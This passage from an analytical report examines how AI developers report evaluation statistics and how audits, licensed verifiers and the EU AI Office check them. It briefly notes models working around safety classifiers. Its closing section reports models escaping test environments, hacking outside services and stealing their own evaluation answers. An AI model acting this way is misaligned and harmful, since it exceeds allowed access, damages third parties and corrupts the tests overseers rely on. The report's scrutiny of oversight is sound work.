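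Developers also correct errors in their cards after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and its change log shows that OpenAI (2026) revised the results of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on 22 September because of a misconfiguration. The entry gives neither the old values nor the new ones, so a reader needs a saved copy of the first version to see how large the error was. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 within two days, including the model name on several figures and the effort level that produced one of the best scores.

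None of these errors looks intended to mislead, and a public change log is much better than a silent edit. The log would be more useful if it gave the old and new values and stated whether the correction affects any threshold. Outsiders can't be expected to find such errors by reading. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of the more detailed public commentaries, Mowshowitz (2026) concentrates on what is new and important and tries to skip material that looks as expected. That kind of review can easily miss a wrong number in a routine section.

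The phrase "within the margin of error" deserves particular suspicion. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses it to describe election-integrity results slightly lower than the previous model's. If it refers to the margin around each score, it could hide a difference that a paired comparison would detect.

Reported rates of rare events have a similar problem with denominators. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 states that certain unwanted behaviours, such as working around safety classifiers, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could mean fewer than 100 cases in a million completions or fewer than 10,000 in a hundred million. The figure also includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

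### Reviews across developers

Two companies are too few to represent the industry, and these two publish more than most. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in late 2025 and found no mention of elicitation methods from five of them, which suggests that other developers' reports leave out more.

Stelling and colleagues provide an earlier baseline in a mapping published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in 2025. They searched companies' public documents for passages that matched the safety measures in the third draft of the Code, and for most measures they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is good evidence that the Code's requirements had precedents in the industry, but weak evidence about the quality of companies' safety work, because a company that mentions testing with outside experts counts as a match whether it hired two experts for a day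 or fifty for a month.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is better suited to checking individual results. They developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and limited it at first to chemical and biological benchmarks. It includes a three-page template and is meant both for developers writing a report and for outsiders judging one. It cannot improve a bad test, but most of the omissions in the Mythos 5.1 card are the kind that a form prevents, because a blank box for something like the number of runs is hard to overlook.

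### Why developers leave things out

Hazard is the strongest reason for leaving details out of a published report. As with the evidence package, it justifies withholding tasks and transcripts, but not the number of attempts, the scoring formula or the interval. Keeping test data hidden doesn't require withholding those details either. Anthropic keeps the RNA and virus-shell sequences secret, but it could publish the eight scores in each condition without weakening the tests.

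Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Measures of how much AI speeds up a company's research could show competitors which methods work. A developer that withholds these measures should at least state the upper bound it compared with its threshold. A statement such as "below 2×, with an upper bound of 1.6×" reveals little about methods and gives an outside reviewer with access to the evidence a specific claim to check. If the upper bound is also too sensitive to publish, the public has to rely on that reviewer.

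Developers also work under great time pressure. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the outside testers got access on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before release. Anthropic sometimes omits slow studies, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier, because it does not expect them to change the assessment. That is a sensible use of limited time if the report names the omitted study and gives the reason.

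Lack of time is a weak reason for leaving out an interval, because software can compute most intervals in seconds from the marks the developer already used to calculate the score. Writing up a complicated evaluation takes longer, and the Code's 15 business days allow for that.

### A complete entry for one evaluation

A developer can avoid most of these gaps by writing a short standard entry for each evaluation, like the hypothetical one below. The same fields would also work as columns in the machine-readable summaries that Illinois will require, and they direct readers with permission to the fuller evidence package.

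| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model succeeds at fewer than 50% of hacking tasks of this type |
| Role in the decision | Determines the cyberattack tier; chosen before testing |
| Model version and setting | Final version, refusals removed, maximum reasoning effort |
| Estimand | Average success rate per attempt on similar tasks |
| Sample | 60 separate tasks, 5 runs each |
| Result | 96 successes in 300 runs, or 32% |
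| Interval and method | 23% to 41%; standard error of the 60 task averages, which have a standard deviation of 0.35 |
| Comparison with the tier | One-sided 95% upper bound of 39%, plus 8 points for better elicitation, gives 47% |
| Grader check | Software checks for the captured file; staff re-marked 50 random runs and changed none |
| Exclusions | None; 4 runs with a crashed network count as failures, and counting them as successes gives 33% |
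| Human baseline | 5 professionals solved 41 of the 60 tasks on average |
| Withheld material | Task descriptions and transcripts, because they contain working attacks |

An outsider can check much of this with a calculator. The standard error is 0.35/√60 ≈ 4.5 points, which gives both the interval and the upper bound. The 50 unchanged marks rule out a grader error rate above about 6%. The 8 points for elicitation are still a judgement, but a reader who thinks 12 is more realistic can see that the model would then no longer clear the tier.

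## Independent evaluators and compliance audits

Anyone can check the arithmetic in a complete report entry, but checking that the 96 successes happened requires access to the developer's records or its model. Two kinds of outsider do this work. An independent external evaluator tests the model and reports what it can do, and a compliance auditor checks whether the developer did what the law or its own published framework requires.

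A developer can pass a compliance audit with very weak statistics. Suppose its framework promises a controlled uplift study before each release, and extra safeguards if the study finds a statistically significant uplift. The developer recruits 15 volunteers per group, finds no significant difference and releases the model without the safeguards. The auditor confirms that the study took place and that the release decision followed from the result, so the developer has complied. But if the model raises the volunteers' pass rate from 20% to 45%, a study of that size has about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. An evaluator asked whether the model helps novices would call the result inconclusive.

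Independent evaluators can test a model well and never learn that the developer later released a different version from the one they tested, or that it ignored the result.

### What the Code asks of outside evaluators

Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers everyone who evaluates a model, inside or outside the company. The team must combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge of the risk. The Code lists three signs of suitable experience: a PhD or equivalent research or engineering work, a published or widely used evaluation method of the person's own, and three years' work in a relevant field. None of these guarantees training in statistics, so a virologist and a software engineer could qualify as a team without either having computed a clustered standard error.

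The developer must give the team adequate access to the model, information, time and resources. The information can include the model's standing instructions, its training data, test sets and earlier results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. SecureBio had 15 business days between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, and at most six with the updated versions.

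Appendix 3.5 requires developers to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. The external evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission. This rule also helps protect later evaluations, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them.

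The Code allows two exemptions from outside testing. One is for models that count as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model. The other applies when the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how large the adjustment should be. A developer that sets its safety margin at 10 points with outside testing should presumably set a larger one without it, and an auditor could at least ask whether the margin changed.

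### What an evaluator can verify at each level of access

Outside evaluators have often had much less time than the Code describes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an evaluator that needs two weeks to build and debug new tasks has to reuse old ones.

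Charnock and colleagues classify access by what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. They define three access levels from these criteria. The last two columns of the table apply the levels to the kinds of claims that developers publish.

| Level | Access | What an evaluator could verify | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
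| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning; minimal information | Success rates on the evaluator's own tasks; whether known attacks work | How the developer obtained its own scores; what fine-tuning would add |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible answers; substantial information | The same rates with less noise; whether the developer's scores fit its stated method | Whether further training would bring out hidden abilities |
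| AL3, white-box | All internal values and the ability to fine-tune; comprehensive information | Whether fine-tuning raises a score; whether test questions leaked, if the information includes training data | How the model behaves in situations that nobody tested |

Black-box access is more useful if the developer also supplies a version of the model without refusals and switches off its filters. The evaluator can then estimate what an attacker would get from the model after defeating the safeguards. Access to the model's written reasoning also helps the evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to.

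Grey-box access can make a score more precise without any new questions. Take 198 multiple-choice questions whose difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial. If the evaluator samples one answer to each, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √((1/12 + 1/6)/198) ≈ 7.0 points,

where 1/12 is the variation between questions and 1/6 the variation between runs. An evaluator who can read the exact probability of each answer no longer has any variation between runs, and the margin falls to 4.0 points. This works only when the model answers immediately. It is little help with a long agent task, where success depends on thousands of tokens.

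Deeper access creates risks for developers. Evaluators who can see a model's answer probabilities may be able to work out details of its architecture, and those who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms, as other industries do. They acknowledge that some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use at scale.

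The mapping of these levels to the Code is less convincing. Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues assign AL1, AL2 and AL3 to these in turn. But Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, so by their mapping AL1, black-box access, would rarely be enough for a full assessment. They also suggest AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation, which under the Code is true of nearly every full assessment. The levels are still useful for describing access, because "AL1 access for four days" is much more specific than "external testing".

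### The audit clause in Illinois

Under Section 10(d) of the Illinois Act, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year from 2028 to audit its compliance with Section 10. That section also requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, and send summaries of risks from internal use to the state.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result. The clause does not stop the developer from choosing a different firm the following year if it disliked the first one's report.

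The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, the first part of that phrase normally refers to standards for auditing financial statements, and the Act names no standard for AI. The Act gives the auditor access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. A developer could argue that a model is not a material, which would let the auditor recompute a score from the records but not rerun the test. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy or remove anything, or restrict note-taking, which would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

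In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The audit clause gives them no right to demand an unredacted report, but the Act's drafters evidently expected that they might hold some, because the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public-records requests.

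The one way an Illinois auditor could object to weak statistics is to invoke the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban is also in Section 10, so the auditor has to check compliance with it. If a developer announces that its model "provides no uplift" based on a study with 15 volunteers per group, an auditor could reasonably call the statement misleading, although the developer could still invoke the good-faith exemption. An auditor making this objection should record the study's minimum detectable effect, because "no uplift" is harder to defend as reasonable when the developer knew that the study would probably miss a doubling.

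### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to undergo an annual compliance audit, in terms copied almost word for word from Illinois. A very large developer would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows no action after the bill went to two committees on 23 July.

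| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Question | Did the developer comply with Section 10? | Did the developer comply with its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
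| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What the government sees | Redacted report | Redacted report | Full report |

Two provisions could improve the statistics. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could require each framework to state its sample sizes and decision rules, which would give compliance auditors a number to check. An applicant for a verifier's licence must also submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use, and the Under Secretary must find the plan adequate before issuing the licence.

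The bill also comes closer than any of the state laws to requiring a second review of the evidence. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. A verifier would have seven days to report anything it learns that invalidates its earlier conclusion. If an official thinks a developer has redacted too much from the public version, the Under Secretary would review the redactions and could read the original.

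The bill's weak point is its definition of acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has no base rate, so two competent verifiers could get identical scores on identical tests and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. In practice, the verdict would depend on the metrics in each verifier's plan, and a developer could choose the verifier with the most lenient plan. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected. For rare catastrophes, though, evidence of inadequate protection might come too late for the threat of revocation to discipline verifiers.

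Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But the immunity would cover careless assessments as well as honest mistakes, so losing its licence would be almost the only penalty for a verifier that used far too small a sample.

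The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argues that it avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law and draws on specialists outside government. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, also welcomed the bill. It says that it takes no donations from AI companies. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin thinks that tying the duties to development spending will spare smaller firms, according to the office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor.

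Developers have accepted compliance audits more readily than licensed verification. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that AI companies backed the Illinois bill, which passed the state House 110 to 0. Parts of the industry resisted an earlier federal draft with licensed verifiers, and one objection was to its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This difference is understandable because a licensed verifier can find a company's safety promises inadequate, whereas a compliance auditor checks only whether the company keeps them.

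### What existing standards would demand

Neither the Illinois Act nor the House bill specifies how sure the auditor must be. ISAE 3000, the accounting profession's standard for assurance on information other than past financial statements, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the developer complied in all material respects". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest material noncompliance.

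Limited and reasonable assurance can require very different amounts of evidence. Suppose an auditor re-marks a random sample of a developer's 1,000 test transcripts and finds no mistakes. If the sample has 20 transcripts, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. With 59 transcripts, that limit falls to 5%. ISAE 3000 prescribes neither sample size, but the smaller one might support a limited-assurance conclusion and would be weak evidence for a reasonable-assurance opinion. An Illinois auditor's report could contain either kind of conclusion, and a reader who sees "substantially complied" would need to check the methods section to find out which.

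Testing laboratories follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to evaluate measurement uncertainty from every significant source, including sampling. Where a rigorous calculation is impossible, they must still estimate the uncertainty from theory or experience. They must report the uncertainty when it affects whether the item meets a limit. When they declare a pass or a fail, they must also state the decision rule they used to account for uncertainty. For example, a laboratory that compared a score of 42% with a limit of 50% would have to disclose whether it required the whole uncertainty interval to lie below the limit.

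This standard addresses most of the omissions found in system cards. It also expects laboratories to compare results with one another. A common measure divides the difference between two results by their combined 95% margins:

E = (x₁ − x₂)/√(U₁² + U₂²).

A value between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. For the first British and Singaporean scores in the joint mathematics test, which had margins of about 1.20 and 1.63 points, this gives

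E = (94.8 − 89.9)/√(1.20² + 1.63²) ≈ 2.4,

a clear failure to agree. With Singapore's corrected score, the size of E falls to about 0.9. Both teams had used the same questions, so a paired comparison would have been stricter, but even the simple check would have exposed the fault.

Neither standard mentions language models. The table shows one way to translate them into things that a developer would have to supply.

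| Item | Limited assurance (ISAE 3000) | Reasonable assurance (ISAE 3000) | Laboratory test (ISO/IEC 17025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A specific claim, tier and decision rule | The same | A validated method and a decision rule for any pass or fail |
| Marks | Item-level results; a few transcripts | Item-level results; enough re-marked transcripts to bound the error rate; evidence that the logging works | Records detailed enough to repeat the test |
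| Uncertainty | An interval, with the formula | An interval that the auditor can recompute, with evidence for each input | An evaluation of every significant source of error |
| Model identity | A version identifier and the developer's written confirmation | Matching hashes of the tested and released weights | Identification of the exact version and configuration tested |
| Conclusion | Nothing suggests that the claim is wrong | The claim is correct in all material respects | A result with its uncertainty |

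The criterion is probably the hardest item for a developer to supply. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be complete, reliable and understandable, among other things, and "appropriate testing" is none of these. A careful auditor would have to refuse to give an opinion, or ask the developer to replace it with a definite criterion before the audit began. The laboratory standard poses a different problem, because models change every few weeks and a method validated on one may fail on the next.

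Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels designed for AI companies. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how much the auditor has to take on trust, which the accounting standard addresses less directly. They are different from the access levels. An evaluator with AL3 access could fine-tune the model and inspect every internal value, yet still learn very little if they tested it on only 20 questions.

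### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most ambitious outside check so far, examined the pace of Anthropic's own research from inside the company. Anthropic had removed internal measures of that pace from its public August risk report.

METR acted as an evaluator here, although it analysed the company's data more than it tested a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, and conducted about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data, which included training metrics, computing power, scores of unreleased models and forecasts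 for a future one. The project's eleven weeks were nearly three times the 20 business days that the Code suggests.

#### The estimate and its uncertainty

METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one capability score. It compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025 and found a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

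That interval does not account for METR's analytical choices, and under other reasonable choices the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR could not say whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also drew on evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

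This reports uncertainty well because it gives the sampling error, the sensitivity to the method and the evaluators' judgement as three separate ranges. METR also attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. METR acknowledges that this figure is a guess, and Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

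Outsiders can test part of the result because METR plotted the index scores. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong user had an AI model redraw the graph with different trend lines. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fitted the points well. The exercise shows that a few dozen points cannot settle whether the lasting acceleration is closer to 1.6-fold or 2-fold. It was informal and does not refute METR, which had considered and rejected a jump alone.

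#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and could publish its broadest conclusions about risk. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

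Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a serious safety argument as well as a commercial one, but outsiders cannot judge how much of the redacted material it covers. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions if the report were unavailable without them, but suggests that Congress obtain the full version. A British parliamentary committee has already asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, declined to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

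The assessment also had limits that a statutory auditor might not have accepted. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion. Under the Illinois clause, an auditor who needed that information for the audit could insist on it. One METR team member had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company it evaluates, and METR pointed out that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

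#### The understated report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

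The distinction matters because a doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's own policy. An estimate of 1.97 is below 2 in the same sense that 42 successes in 100 tasks are below a 50% tier, and the margin is far smaller. For a one-sided 95% bound to stay below 2, the standard error would have to be under

(2 − 1.97)/1.645 ≈ 0.018,

or about 1% of the estimate. METR's interval for the AECI ratio, a related measure, implies a standard error of about 16%. Nothing in the published statement was false. A compliance auditor who checked it against the private report would have found a central estimate below 2, as stated, and might have moved on. METR asked whether the evidence could support the claim, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold already.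 It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Cotra reads the policy's threshold as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. On that reading, Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

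In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. Part of that evidence came from a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Such a mistake could matter in a survey of 20 people. If all 20 say no, the 95% upper bound on the share of people who would say yes is about 14%, but if the missing answer would have been yes, the bound rises to about 22%.

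METR found the miscount because it could see the evidence behind the summary. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the research acceleration figures in this way. Anthropic could give a second qualified evaluator the same data under the same confidentiality terms and let it publish its own ratio and interval. Readers still would not see the evidence, but they would learn whether two teams with access to it reached the same figure.

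## How the European Commission can test a model itself

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to give it access to a general-purpose model. It can then run its own tests on the model and compare its figures with the developer's. It does not need the developer's consent, whereas METR could see only what Anthropic allowed.

### From documents to access

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, but the office must consult the AI Board first. The first ground is to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information the office has already demanded is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according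 to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The office therefore has to ask for documents before it tests a model for compliance. It can test a model to investigate a systemic risk without requesting documents first, and the words "in particular" suggest that it need not wait for an alert either.

Before it demands access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then adopts a decision that states the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

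The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as the ability to inspect and change the running system's state. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which is more than most private evaluators get.

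The decision can also set a minimum speed, which affects how large a sample is practical. Suppose the Commission wants 400 runs of a hacking task and each run generates 500,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a second per run, the test would take 23 days if the runs were done one after another, or 28 hours with 20 in parallel.

The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that could record the tests. This keeps the questions from the developer, as the Code's rule for external evaluators does, but it leaves the Commission with the only full record of the test.

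### Who runs the tests

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use ordinary procurement.

When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer concerned or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the same expert before, presumably because an expert who depends on repeat work may want to please the client.

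A developer can object to an expert, but an objection is grounds for the Commission to end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria. An expert with a mild conflict of interest would probably keep the appointment.

### From findings to a fine

If the tests reveal a breach or a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Alternatively, the developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this option to the settlement procedure in EU competition law.

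To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before that, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight suggests an infringement. The regulation does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

The developer gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Annexes of evidence do not count towards the page limit, so the developer can attach a results file and an analysis script. The deadline is more restrictive than the page limit, because 21 days include only about 15 working days and the Code treats 20 working days as adequate for an evaluation. A developer that wants to rerun the Commission's tests should therefore ask at once for an extension, which the regulation allows.

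After receiving the findings, the developer can see the documents cited in them, minus confidential passages. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer can normally see the whole file unredacted, provided they do not pass it on. An outside statistician could therefore check the marks without revealing secret test questions to the developer's engineers. But the right of access excludes the Commission's "internal documents", and the regulation is unclear on whether these include raw marks from the Commission's own tests. If they do, the developer might be unable to recompute its score.

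The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Developers that follow the Code may delete incident records after five years, so they could lose evidence they later need for their defence.

### Contesting a finding on statistical grounds

The regulation sets no statistical standard for the Commission's own tests and does not mention sample sizes, margins of error or repeat runs. The Code's standard of rigour binds only the developers that signed it. The main checks on the quality of the Commission's tests come afterwards, when the developer replies and if the Court of Justice reviews a fine, which it can cancel, reduce or increase under Article 101.

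A developer could raise a statistical objection, because the Act gives it the right to be heard before the Commission fines it. Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on what the Commission has to prove. In competition cases the Commission must prove the infringement, and the same would probably apply under the Act.

Take a danger tier of 50% on a type of hacking task, and suppose the Commission's experts see 56 successes in 100 separate tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above the tier, they need a lower bound above 50%, but

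0.56 − 1.645 × √(0.56 × 0.44/100) ≈ 0.478.

The Commission would need at least 59 successes to prove its claim, and a developer would need 41 or fewer to prove the opposite. If there are 42 to 58 successes, neither side can prove its claim, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

The Commission can avoid this difficulty by arguing that the developer released the model without adequate evidence that it was below the tier, rather than trying to prove that the model is above it. The result of 56 in 100 would support that argument, and so would recalculating the developer's own interval. For a developer that signed the Code, this charge is the more dangerous of the two, because the Code requires signatories to determine that the risk is acceptable before they proceed.

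A developer could have a strong objection if the Commission treated rewordings of the same scenario as independent tests. Suppose the developer claims a harm rate of no more than 1%, and the Commission sends 300 requests, made up of 10 scenarios in 30 wordings each. The model complies with all 30 wordings of one scenario and refuses everything else. Treating the results as independent gives a rate of 10% and an interval from 7% to 14%, which seems to refute the claim. But if exactly 1% of all scenarios had this weakness, the claim would be true, and a sample of ten scenarios would include at least one of them about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The Commission would have found a weakness that the developer ought to fix, but it would not have disproved the claim.

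If the Commission checks 20 risk areas and accuses the developer of exceeding the tier in whichever one looks worst, it should also correct for the 20 comparisons, because the error to guard against here, unlike in a developer's own safety claim, is a false accusation. With the Bonferroni correction, it would need 65 successes in 100 instead of 59.

A developer could not easily blame sampling error for a large gap between its result and the Commission's. If the developer reported a success rate of 32% with a standard error of 4.5 points and the Commission measured 56% with a standard error of 5 points, the 24-point gap would be about 3.6 times the standard error of the difference. The set-up, the marking or the model version would have to explain the gap, and the table shows what each side would need to argue about each of these.

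| Point in dispute | Evidence the Commission needs | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Every mark, the estimand and the formula | Its own interval from the same marks |
| Related prompts | A list of which prompts share a scenario | A clustered calculation |
| Elicitation | Reasons why a realistic attacker could use the same tools and budget | A rerun with its own scaffold and an equal budget |
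| Marking | Blind re-marking of a random sample by people | Its own marks for the same transcripts |
| Model version | Hashes of the weights and configuration it tested | Hashes of the released version |

Many cases may never involve statistics, because the Commission can fine a developer for conduct that is much easier to prove than a success rate. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, points out that refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is enough for a fine.

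### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first known inquiries under these powers concern how developers contain their models during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet and steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

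Both episodes matter for measurement as well as security. If a model steals the answers, its score no longer measures its ability to do the tasks, although the theft is strong evidence of its hacking ability.

The Commission was already talking to both companies before its powers began. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiries on 14 October. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The office's first round of requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release.

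On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So the Commission had not yet demanded access to either company's models. If it finds the replies insufficient, it will have met the main condition for a compliance evaluation under Article 92.

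The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act requires such a report. OpenAI did file a report about agents that had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, but the Commission would not disclose when OpenAI filed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its deadline.

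### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before its developer places it on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the summer's incidents are outside the Commission's authority because they happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus and describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

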